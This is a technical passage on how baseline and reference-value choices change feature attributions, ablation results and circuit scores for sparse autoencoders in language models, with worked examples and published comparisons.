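For a linear model, $F(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree. If $r_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$, its contribution is

$$w_i(x_i - r_i).$$

Changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's contribution on every input. The difference between its contributions on two inputs therefore stays the same, but the size and sign of its contribution on any one input, and its rank among the features, can change.

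Chen and colleagues show how easy it is to choose a baseline without noticing. They consider a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for one man with an all-zero baseline. If the data record men as 0, the baseline is also a man, so gender contributes nothing. If the data record men as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the baseline is a woman and gender contributes −10.

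The coding no longer matters when the baseline is the average. If half of the people in the data are men, gender contributes −5 under either coding. But the comparison is then with a half-male, half-female person who does not appear in the data.

### The product example

When features interact, the baseline can affect more than a constant. For example, the output from the start of this section, $F = z_1 z_2$, is 6 at $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$, and 4 at a baseline of (4, 1).

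We can switch the features from their baseline values to their actual ones in two orders. If feature 1 switches first, the output falls from 4 to 2, and feature 2 then raises it from 2 to 6. If feature 2 switches first, the output rises from 4 to 12, and feature 1 then lowers it from 12 to 6. Feature 1 contributes −2 in the first order and −6 in the second, or −4 on average. Feature 2 contributes 4 and 8, or 6 on average.

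For any baseline $(r_1, r_2)$, the two contributions are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{(z_1 - r_1)(z_2 + r_2)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{(z_2 - r_2)(z_1 + r_1)}{2}.$$

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values give the same attributions for a product of any number of features, as *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
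|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but feature 1 looks as important as feature 2 in the first row, irrelevant in the third, and harmful in the fourth. Its strength of 2 is above the baseline in the first two rows, equal to it in the third, and below it in the fourth. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) both give an output of zero, so the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero doesn't settle whether feature 1 should get half the credit or none.

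Moving the centre changes the contributions in the same way as changing the baseline. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are SAE feature strengths and the centre moves by one unit along each feature's direction, the code becomes (1, 2) and the output as a function of the new code is $(z_1 + 1)(z_2 + 1)$. An all-zero baseline now gives contributions of 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 3, the same as the baseline (1, 1) gave in the old code.

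Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can disagree for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because that input is the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values split the output equally, because changing either input alone leaves the output at zero. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between the methods in small neural networks trained on simulated data, but they tested just two examples.

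### Why uniqueness theorems leave the baseline open

People often justify Shapley values with a theorem that no other method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a version for models with continuous inputs. Apart from some technical requirements, baseline Shapley is the only method that meets these five:

- Linearity: the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the contributions for each.
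- Dummy: a feature that the model does not use gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles, equal values and equal baseline values get equal contributions.
- Affine scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a feature does not change its contribution.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its contribution.

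If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients is the only such method. Proportionality requires each feature's contribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

The conditions apply only after someone has chosen a model, an input and a baseline. All four rows of the product table come from the same method, so they all satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem determines how to divide the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but a researcher still has to choose both.

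Under affine scale invariance, the choice of a scale's zero point doesn't affect attributions, provided we convert the baseline along with the input. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the property with a model that takes a temperature, whose contribution should be the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A baseline of 0 °C must then become 32 °F. Keeping the number 0 would set the baseline to 0 °F, or about −18 °C, and give a different contribution.

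The original theorem about Shapley values leaves even more choices unspecified, because it takes as given the function $v$ that gives each group's total. Every method of filling in absent features produces a different $v$, and the theorem holds separately for each one. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because these versions differ, the theorem's uniqueness result gives no meaningful reason to choose any one of them.

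Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) reach a similar conclusion from statistics in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. (SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.) They point out that the baseline is part of the quantity being estimated. More data or computing power can make the estimate for a given baseline more accurate, but can't show which baseline is right.

### One baseline or many

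Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on a single arbitrary point, but it still requires choosing a distribution of baselines. The average can also hide large differences between them. Feature 1 contributes an average of 0.25 over the four equally weighted baselines in the product table, which suggests that it is nearly irrelevant, but its contribution ranges from −4 to 3.

Averaging a feature's contribution over several baselines also generally gives a different result from measuring it relative to the average baseline, although the two agree in a linear model. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and an output that is their product. When both features are 1, each contributes 0.5 relative to (0, 0) and nothing relative to (1, 1), for an average of 0.25. Relative to the average baseline, (0.5, 0.5), each contributes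 0.375. That baseline never occurs in the data, and the output there, 0.25, is half the true average output.

### Marginal and conditional baselines

With many baselines, a researcher must also decide whether the values for absent features should be consistent with the features that are present. Marginal Shapley values take them from randomly chosen examples, while conditional Shapley values take them only from examples that match the present features.

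Suppose again that two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that both are now 1, but this time the output is $z_1$. The average output is 0.5, so the two contributions must sum to 0.5. The marginal version gives all of it to feature 1, since changing feature 2 has no effect on the output. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each, because whichever feature comes first in the order gets the full 0.5. If feature 2 comes first, knowing that it is on also reveals that feature 1 is on, which raises the expected output to 1 and leaves nothing for feature 1 to add.

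Sundararajan and Najmi observed this in a model that predicts diabetes progression. The model used only 3 of the 10 available measurements, but conditional Shapley values also assigned credit to the other 7, while baseline Shapley assigned them none. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned it importance because it was correlated with measurements the model used.

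Chen and colleagues defend marginal values for describing how the model computes its output, and conditional values for describing which features carry information about the output. However, computing marginal values means feeding the model unrealistic combinations, such as one person's weight with another person's body mass index.

The conditional version can give uninformative contributions when exact matches are rare. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in an input is unique in the data, all features get equal contributions, whatever the model does. Once the first feature in an order is present, the only matching example is the input itself, so that feature gets the whole difference, and each feature comes first equally often. Accepting approximate matches helps, but the contributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

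Herren and colleagues calculated how much the distribution matters for the linear model $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1):

| Distribution of baselines | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, centred on zero | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated features, centred on zero, conditional | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent features, centred on the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

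The contributions in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the output for this input and the average output are both zero. Feature 2 has a weight of 1.5 in all three cases, but its contribution is almost zero when the method accounts for the correlations.

### Experiments on tables of data

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets: motion sensor readings, card payments, crime statistics, emails, and records used to predict reoffending. They combined the baselines with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP. For each combination, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's F1 score fell.

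No baseline was best in every case. Averages over training examples, Gaussian noise, blurred inputs and constants generally did well, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did little or no better than a random control. In the image experiments of Sturmfels and colleagues, by contrast, uniform noise was among the better choices. Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better when it resembles the data, which random or extreme values in a table often don't.

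Constants may have done so well because the researchers rescaled every continuous column to have a mean of zero before training. If the constant was zero, as in their example, it was the average for those columns. The same constant might have done much worse on the original values.

### The baseline used for scoring

Tests like these also need a baseline, because they must replace the features they remove with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of replacement changes which attribution method scores best. They used more than 15 methods to rank the pixels in over 2,000 photographs, then scored the rankings with the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first and gives better scores when the output falls faster. The order of the methods changed substantially across 11 replacements, including zeros, averages, noise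 and shuffled patches, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

A linear model shows why. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so ranking features by $w_i x_i$, as integrated gradients does with an all-zero baseline, gets the best possible score. If the test instead adds random noise to each removed feature, the average change depends only on $w_i$, and ranking by $w_i x_i$ is no longer guaranteed to score best. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which rank by $w_i$, are then best. However, their noise has a positive average, so by their definition the reverse order would get the lowest score. Either way, the test no longer accounts for the input's values.

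The same algebra works for any fixed replacement $r$. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the contribution that integrated gradients gives feature $i$ with $r$ as the baseline. A deletion test therefore tends to favour attributions that use the same baseline, which may be why the blurred baseline did well when Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels by blurring. For SAEs, the algebra implies that a zero-ablation test would favour rankings calculated from an all-zero code, and a mean-ablation test would favour those calculated from the average code.

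Another common test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't count this in its favour. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training images, so the test may mostly measure how quickly a method produces an image that resembles them.

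### Silent features and the choice of code

The experiments in this section used pixels and tabular data, not SAE codes. Researchers have compared replacement values in SAE ablations and ranked SAE features by integrated gradients, as the next section describes. The following claims about baselines for SAE codes are deductions from the formulas.

With an all-zero code as the baseline, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give inactive features zero credit. This keeps the list of contributions short, since few features are active on any one token. But it also rules out any explanation in which a feature's absence matters, just as a black baseline for images rules out explanations in which black pixels matter.

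If the baseline is the code from another prompt, a feature can have a nonzero contribution even when it is inactive. Suppose the output is the model's score for an English word, and each unit of a feature for French text lowers that score by 0.4. The feature's activation is 0 on an English prompt and 10 on a French translation of it. On the English prompt, the feature contributes −0.4 × (0 − 10) = 4 relative to the translation, but nothing relative to the all-zero code. A feature for the topic of the text, if it is equally strong in both languages, contributes relative to the all-zero code but not relative to the translation.

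The average code falls between these two. If the French feature has an average strength of 0.05, it contributes only 0.02 when silent. A dense feature with an average of 5 and the same effect per unit would contribute 2 when silent. With this baseline, most silent features therefore contribute very little individually, but there may be millions of them, and their contributions can add up.

The SAE's centre matters as well, because it determines what the all-zero code stands for. In the example of two kinds of input from the section on centres, inputs of kind A produce the activation vector (10, 1), and inputs of kind B produce (10, −1). Suppose a later layer simply reads the second number, so the output is 1 for A and −1 for B. With the all-zero code as the baseline, the four centres give these contributions:

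| Centre | Contribution on A | Contribution on B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | None, the code is empty | "B" feature: −2 |
| (10, −1) | "A" feature: 2 | None, the code is empty |
| (10, 0.8) | "A" feature: 0.2 | "B" feature: −1.8 |
| (0, 0) | "A" feature: 1 | "B" feature: −1 |

With the centre at (10, 1), no feature in the dictionary accounts for the output on A, because the baseline already gives that output. With the centre at (10, −1), the "A" feature accounts for a change of 2. The difference between A and B is 2 in every row.

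Real SAEs add two complications. First, the reconstruction is imperfect, so the features' contributions add up to the difference in output between two reconstructions, which may differ from the change in the model's actual output. Researchers can account for the discrepancy by treating the reconstruction error as another input with its own baseline. Second, integrated gradients evaluates the model at codes the encoder may be unable to produce, such as those in which a JumpReLU feature's strength is between zero and its threshold.

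## Which single features look important: published comparisons

In a 2026 experiment on the language model Gemma 2 2B, one attention head seemed to drive an SAE feature under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A different measurement in GPT-2, of how often the most important features reappear when the SAE is retrained, gave almost the same result with both methods. Whether the methods agree depends on how often the ablated part is active, whether other parts cancel its effect, and whether the researcher removes a feature, a head or a whole direction.

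### An attention head with two opposite effects

In a sequence of the form "A B … A", a model can predict B by finding the earlier A and copying what came after it, which is called induction. In May 2026, an independent researcher looked for an SAE feature that detects this pattern and for the attention head that drives the feature. Attention heads work in parallel within a layer, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

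The researcher trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences containing the pattern. The feature that responded most relative to matched control sequences fired on the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured how the feature's strength changed. For mean ablation, the researcher computed the average over the same kind of artificial sequence.

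| Ablated head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, but under mean ablation, removing any single head changed the feature by at most about 14%, and removing head 3 made it slightly stronger. For another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, both methods showed a drop of about 30% when head 6 was ablated.

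The head's reference value differed between the two columns, but the SAE, its centre and the zero point of the feature's strength were the same in both.

The researcher's explanation is that zero ablation puts the model in an unnatural state, because head outputs are never exactly zero in training. But the feature may also depend on a steady contribution from head 3. Suppose the feature has a strength of 7 on every sequence, with 4 coming from head 3. Zero ablation lowers the strength to 3, a fall of 57%. Mean ablation leaves it at 7, because the head's average output also contributes 4. Every sequence contained a repetition, so averaging over them could preserve the signal the researcher was looking for.

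Mean ablation can also hide a contribution that varies, because it may raise strength on some sequences and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel in the average. A small change in average strength is therefore only weak evidence that head 3 doesn't contribute. Comparing strengths sequence by sequence would reveal the variation, and averaging the head's output over ordinary text would help test for a steady contribution.

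The percentages come from one SAE on one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation. SAEs trained from two other random seeds also had a feature for repeated tokens among their five most responsive features.

### A direction that remains after centring

Delisle and Tan asked whether the features ranked most important by ablation reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually five SAEs per model. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and kept 64 features active per token.

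Even after the mean activation was subtracted before training, 70–99.9% of the remaining variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The proposed cause is "massive activations", extremely large values in a few coordinates on a small number of tokens, often the first token of a text. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens had unusually long activation vectors.

Subtracting a fixed centre cannot remove this kind of variation. Suppose 1% of tokens have the value 1,000 along some direction and all others have 0. The mean is 10, so centring on it changes the values to 990 and −10, but the variance stays at 9,900. If the variances in all other directions add up to 100, this direction holds 99% of the total. Centring on the geometric median instead would leave ordinary tokens close to zero, but the rare ones would still be about 1,000 away.

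The problem is mostly confined to the first token in some models but not in others. When Delisle and Tan excluded that token, the direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### How often the top features recur

Delisle and Tan defined a feature's importance as the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in a second SAE trained on the same data.

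In GPT-2, 46.6% of all active features recurred, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did. The rate was 4.0% for the top 50 ranked by mean ablation. The same pattern appeared in every model where the dominant direction accounted for at least 93% of the variance.

They also ranked features without removing them. One ranking multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient of the loss and summed the absolute values over all tokens. The top 50 features in this ranking recurred at a rate of 12.5% in GPT-2. Another ranking used integrated gradients with the all-zero code as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred, first for the whole dictionary and then for the top 50 under each method.

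| Model | All active features | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Integrated gradients | Marginal resampling | Support-preserving resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 34.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
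| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 31.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

For every model except GPT-2, the resampling columns cover only some features, chosen partly because other methods had ranked them highly. Some of the integrated-gradient calculations for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B also missed the researchers' accuracy target.

These percentages measure how often features recur across training runs, not how much the rankings of different methods overlap. Zero ablation's 5.5% and mean ablation's 4.0% in GPT-2 could come from nearly the same 50 features or from two lists that share none. A recurring feature may also be unimportant in the second SAE, because its match could be any feature there. And a feature can recur without having the effect that an ablation seems to show.

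The two Gemma models have the weakest dominant directions, which account for 78% and 70% of the variance. Their most important features recurred more often than average under every kind of ablation, but less often than average under integrated gradients. For these models, the choice between ablation and gradients affected recurrence much more than the choice between zero and the mean.

### Why zero and mean ablation gave similar rates

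Most of GPT-2's top features fire on few tokens. On tokens with unusually long activation vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction, compared with about 3 on other tokens. If a feature is on at one fixed strength for 1.4% of tokens, the average squared edit is only 1.4% larger under zero ablation than under mean ablation, by the $1/(1-p)$ rule. An attention head produces some output on every token, so the two methods need not give similar results for head 3.

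Marginal resampling should also resemble zero ablation for these features, apart from the occasional insertion, since nearly all the values it draws are zeros.

Support-preserving resampling hardly changes a feature whose strength is nearly constant, so that feature drops down the ranking. This probably explains the jump to 83.0% in GPT-2, where the massive activations occur almost entirely on the first token. But the top 50 features in Pythia-1.4B still recurred at a rate of only 27.5%, or 42.5% when the replacement values came from similar positions in the text. Setting features to zero therefore can't be the whole reason the top features fail to recur.

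GPT-2's ranking depends heavily on the first token. In a separate experiment with ten seeds, Delisle and Tan excluded that token when measuring the loss, without retraining the SAEs, and the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%.

### How two features can cancel

An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. Delisle and Tan prove that a TopK SAE can do this perfectly in infinitely many ways, with solutions built from pairs of features.

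Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The two decoder directions are

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

To reconstruct an activation of size $a$ along $v$, both features need the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their contributions along $u$ then cancel.

For example, let $a = 14$ and $\cos\theta = 0.28$. Both features then have a strength of 25. Their contributions, written as (amount along $v$, amount along $u$), are (7, 24) and (7, −24), which add up to (14, 0).

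| Features removed | What remains | Distance from (14, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (14, 0) | 0 |
| The first | (7, −24) | 25 |
| The second | (7, 24) | 25 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 14 |

Removing one feature moves the activation vector further than removing both. Most of the movement is along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Ablation would rank each feature as important, even though it mainly measures the damage from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE. These two features fire together, unlike the opposite pairs among dense features, which fire at different times.

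A second SAE could use the same construction with another perpendicular direction in place of $u$. Each of its features would have a cosine of only 0.08 with either of the first SAE's two features, so none would count as a match. Both SAEs would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

Real SAEs show signs of this mechanism. Delisle and Tan took each of the 50 most important features and removed only the part of its contribution outside the dominant direction, leaving the reconstruction along that direction unchanged. In GPT-2, this did 97.5% as much damage, in total, as removing the whole features. In Llama-3.1-8B, where more of the top features recur, the figure was 71%.

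The effects of removing features one at a time also add up to more than the effect of removing many together. For GPT-2's top 50 features, the separate increases in loss sum to 4.8, but removing 455 features aligned with the dominant direction at once raised the loss by only 2.4.

The construction works because TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are. In the example, a single feature along $v$ would need a strength of 14, while the pair has a total strength of 50. An L1 penalty on total strength therefore favours the single feature, just as it favoured the shortest route from the centre in Dorrell's derivation. Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had recurrence rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

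With the penalty, however, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 rose from about 65 to 1,300, rather than leaving one clean feature for the direction. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but separate training runs now produced similar ones.

### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training. They subtracted each token's component along $v$, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the output. The reconstruction is then

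$$\hat{x} = \mu + b + \big(v \cdot (x - \mu)\big)v + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $b$ is a learned bias. Everything before the sum is the starting point to which the features add. In an ordinary SAE this point is the same for every input, but here it moves along $v$ from token to token. The features no longer have to represent massive activations, and an all-zero code stands for a different vector on each token.

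In GPT-2, the change raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 5.5% to 73.0% under zero ablation. It also made the choice of ranking method matter much less. Across the five methods in the table above, recurrence ranged from 4.0% to 83.0% before the change and from 71.5% to 85.0% after it. Recurrence across the whole dictionary fell only slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%, so the change affected which features ranked highest much more than how reproducible the dictionary was.

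The gain was large where the dominant direction was strong, and small in the Gemma models. The same pattern appeared across layers of Pythia-1.4B. At layer 12, where a separate experiment found that the direction accounted for 93% of the variance, removing it raised the rate from 8% to 92%. At the last layer, the direction accounted for only 11% of the variance, and the rate was already 96% before the direction was removed.

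The method also improved reconstruction. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output increased the loss by 44% less than before in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 8% less in GPT-2. The method stores one extra number per token, but nearly all of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B remained when the researchers compensated by allowing one fewer feature.

For an existing SAE, an easier remedy is to exclude features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. In GPT-2, this removed 2.3% of active features, and 77.5% of the new top 50 recurred. The new top 50 had about a seventh of the old top 50's average effect on the loss.

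### Whether the new top features are more meaningful

Features that recur may still have no recognisable meaning. To test for meaning, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the 100 most important features and another use the description to predict where the feature fires. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, GPT-2's top features scored 0.47 before the researchers removed the dominant direction and 0.73 afterwards. Randomly chosen features scored about 0.75 both times. With the two language models' roles swapped, the top features improved only from 0.67 to 0.72, and in Llama-3.1-8B their score fell.

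Another test measured whether changing feature strengths could make a model switch between "is" and "are". The researchers picked five features from the top 50 of a ranking and copied their strengths from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. With the ordinary rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With aligned features excluded, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. In the first three models, then, the features picked from the ordinary rankings were of little use for this task, but even those from the corrected rankings often failed.

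The dominant direction also distorts variance explained, the most common measure of reconstruction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance around the mean, but 99.89% of that variance lay along the one direction, and the SAEs left a third of the remaining variance unexplained. Some published SAEs avoid most of this gap because their developers rescaled the activations or left out extreme ones. Delisle and Tan checked only reconstruction in those SAEs, so their recurrence figures apply only to the SAEs they trained themselves.

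### Ablating the direction itself

The choice of average mattered much more when Delisle and Tan ablated the dominant direction in the network without an SAE. They replaced each token's component along that direction with either the average over all tokens or the average for that token's position in the text. The table gives the model's loss.

| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average for the position |
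|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

The direction looks important in all four models with the overall average, but almost irrelevant in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B with a separate average for each position. These two models depend on the very large value on the first token, but that value is so similar from text to text that an average can replace it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the model also depends on information in the component that position does not predict.

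The activations had been centred for SAE training, so zero along this direction is the overall average. A researcher who set the centred component to zero would get the third column's results, even if they thought of this as zero ablation.

### Features that are silent on the last token

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of an ablation without running it. They tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one published SAE for each. The prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features with a statistical test that used only activations and outputs, which gave 756 combinations of feature and task.

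The first way uses a linear probe, which fits a straight line to predict the answer's log-probability from the position of the last token's activation vector along the feature's direction. The predicted effect is the slope times the average change that an ablation makes at the last token. The second way uses gradients, multiplying the change at each token by the model's sensitivity there and adding up the results.

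Suppose that in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature has a strength of 10 on "Turkey" and 0 everywhere else. Zero ablation doesn't change the feature on "speak", where its strength is already 0, so the probe predicts no effect. But attention can carry information from "Turkey" to "speak", so the ablation may well change the model's answer.

On every token after the first, mean ablation sets the feature to its average for the task. If the average is 2, the feature's strength falls from 10 to 2 on "Turkey" and rises from 0 to 2 on "speak". The probe now predicts an effect, because the ablation adds the feature to "speak", the only token the probe reads.

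The table shows the share of all combinations studied in which each problem occurred. "No change" means the probe predicted almost no change even though the gradient estimate was not negligible.

| Model | No change, zero ablation | No change, mean ablation | Opposite sign, zero ablation | Opposite sign, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 1% | 11% | 29% |
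| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 1% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 13% | 35% |

In 213 of the 217 "no change" cases under zero ablation, the feature never fired on the last token. Mean ablation removed almost all of the "no change" cases, but the probe then predicted the wrong sign more often on three of the four models. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and for mean ablation on GPT-2 are based on 25 or fewer combinations.

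Under zero ablation, probes that read an average over all the prompt's tokens missed at most 2% of the edits, but they still gave a different sign from the gradient estimate in 16–54% of cases.

In the formula, mean ablation leaves only the covariance between a feature's strength and the output's sensitivity, but in practice it can also leave part of the other term. Guo and colleagues used the average for a whole task but calculated effects within groups of prompts that had the same answer and length. A group's average at a given position could be quite different from the task average, so part of the other term remained. The covariance was the larger of the two terms in only 22–52% of cases under mean ablation, not much more than the 17–52% under zero ablation.

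### How far gradients can be trusted

Guo and colleagues then ran the single-feature zero ablations to check the predictions. Gradients gave the right sign 91–97% of the time, but the probe was right only 17–35% of the time, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

Gradients were less reliable at predicting the size of effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects, averaged over tasks, was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. The tests used only zero ablation, so gradients may not be as accurate for mean ablation.

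One prompt illustrates how different the two kinds of evidence can be. Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature with the strongest statistical evidence raised this to 35.3%. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradients predicted both changes closely. The researchers chose this example to show the contrast, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur.

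Gradients did better than correlations at choosing which features to remove. The researchers selected up to ten features per task and zeroed them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradients had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Gradients had a smaller advantage over the statistical test that had supplied the original features, and that advantage could have been due to the particular tasks.

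A gradient describes only small changes, so ranking features by gradient should become less accurate as the edit grows. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding each feature's direction to the last token's activation vector in different amounts. They used 28 combinations of model and task, some of which differed from those in the previous test, and checked whether the selected feature with the largest gradient also had the largest effect per unit added. It did in all 28 when the amount was one standard deviation of the activation along that direction, in 16 when it was the feature's highest observed strength, and in 5 when it was five times that strength. Choosing at random would be expected to succeed in 3.3.

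## Which sets of features look sufficient: circuits and their scores

A circuit is a small set of features claimed to be enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers test this claim by ablating every feature outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit may contain a few dozen features out of many thousands, so the test sets nearly every feature to its reference value.

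### What remains after ablating everything else

Let $C$ be the set of features in the circuit, and let $r_i$ be the reference value of feature $i$. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}_C = b + \sum_{i \in C} z_i d_i + \sum_{i \notin C} r_i d_i.$$

With constant reference values, the first and last terms are the same for every input, so together they act as a new centre. If the circuit is empty, zero ablation leaves only the old centre, $b$. Mean ablation leaves

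$$b + \sum_i E[z_i]\, d_i = E[\hat{x}],$$

which is the average reconstruction, because the decoder only multiplies and adds.

Suppose the two features in the toy SAE centred at (10, 4) have average strengths of 0.5 and 1. Setting both to zero gives (10, 4), and setting both to their means gives (10.5, 5). For an input with the code (2, 3), the full reconstruction is (12, 7). A circuit containing only feature 1 gives (12, 4) under zero ablation and (12, 5) under mean ablation.

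The two empty circuits also have very different codes. Under mean ablation, every feature that ever fires is slightly on, and the strengths add up to the average total of a normal code. An SAE that usually has 64 active features may have thousands. No ordinary input produces such a code, but it decodes to the mean of the SAE's reconstructions, which is the single vector with the smallest average squared distance to them.

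### What happens to the reconstruction error

The SAE also misses part of each activation vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They treated the error at each token position as an extra node that a circuit can include or leave out.

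With every feature ablated, what remains depends on the treatment of the error as well:

| | Error left as it is | Error set to its average | Error set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at zero | $b + \varepsilon(x)$ | $b + E[\varepsilon]$ | $b$ |
| Features at their means | $E[\hat{x}] + \varepsilon(x)$ | $E[x]$ | $E[\hat{x}]$ |

The layer's average activation, $E[x]$, is the only entry that doesn't depend on the SAE. The supposedly empty circuit in the first column still varies with the input and passes on whatever the SAE missed. Marks and colleagues set both features and errors to their averages at each token position, so their empty circuit leaves the average activation at that position.

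When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, however many features the circuit had. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residual-stream errors in a circuit for the larger model Gemma 2 2B completely destroyed its performance.

Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, object that error nodes make bad SAEs look better. The less an SAE reconstructs, the more information its error nodes carry, and the fewer features a circuit needs. An SAE whose features never fire would have an error of $x - b$, and a circuit made only of error nodes would reproduce the model perfectly.

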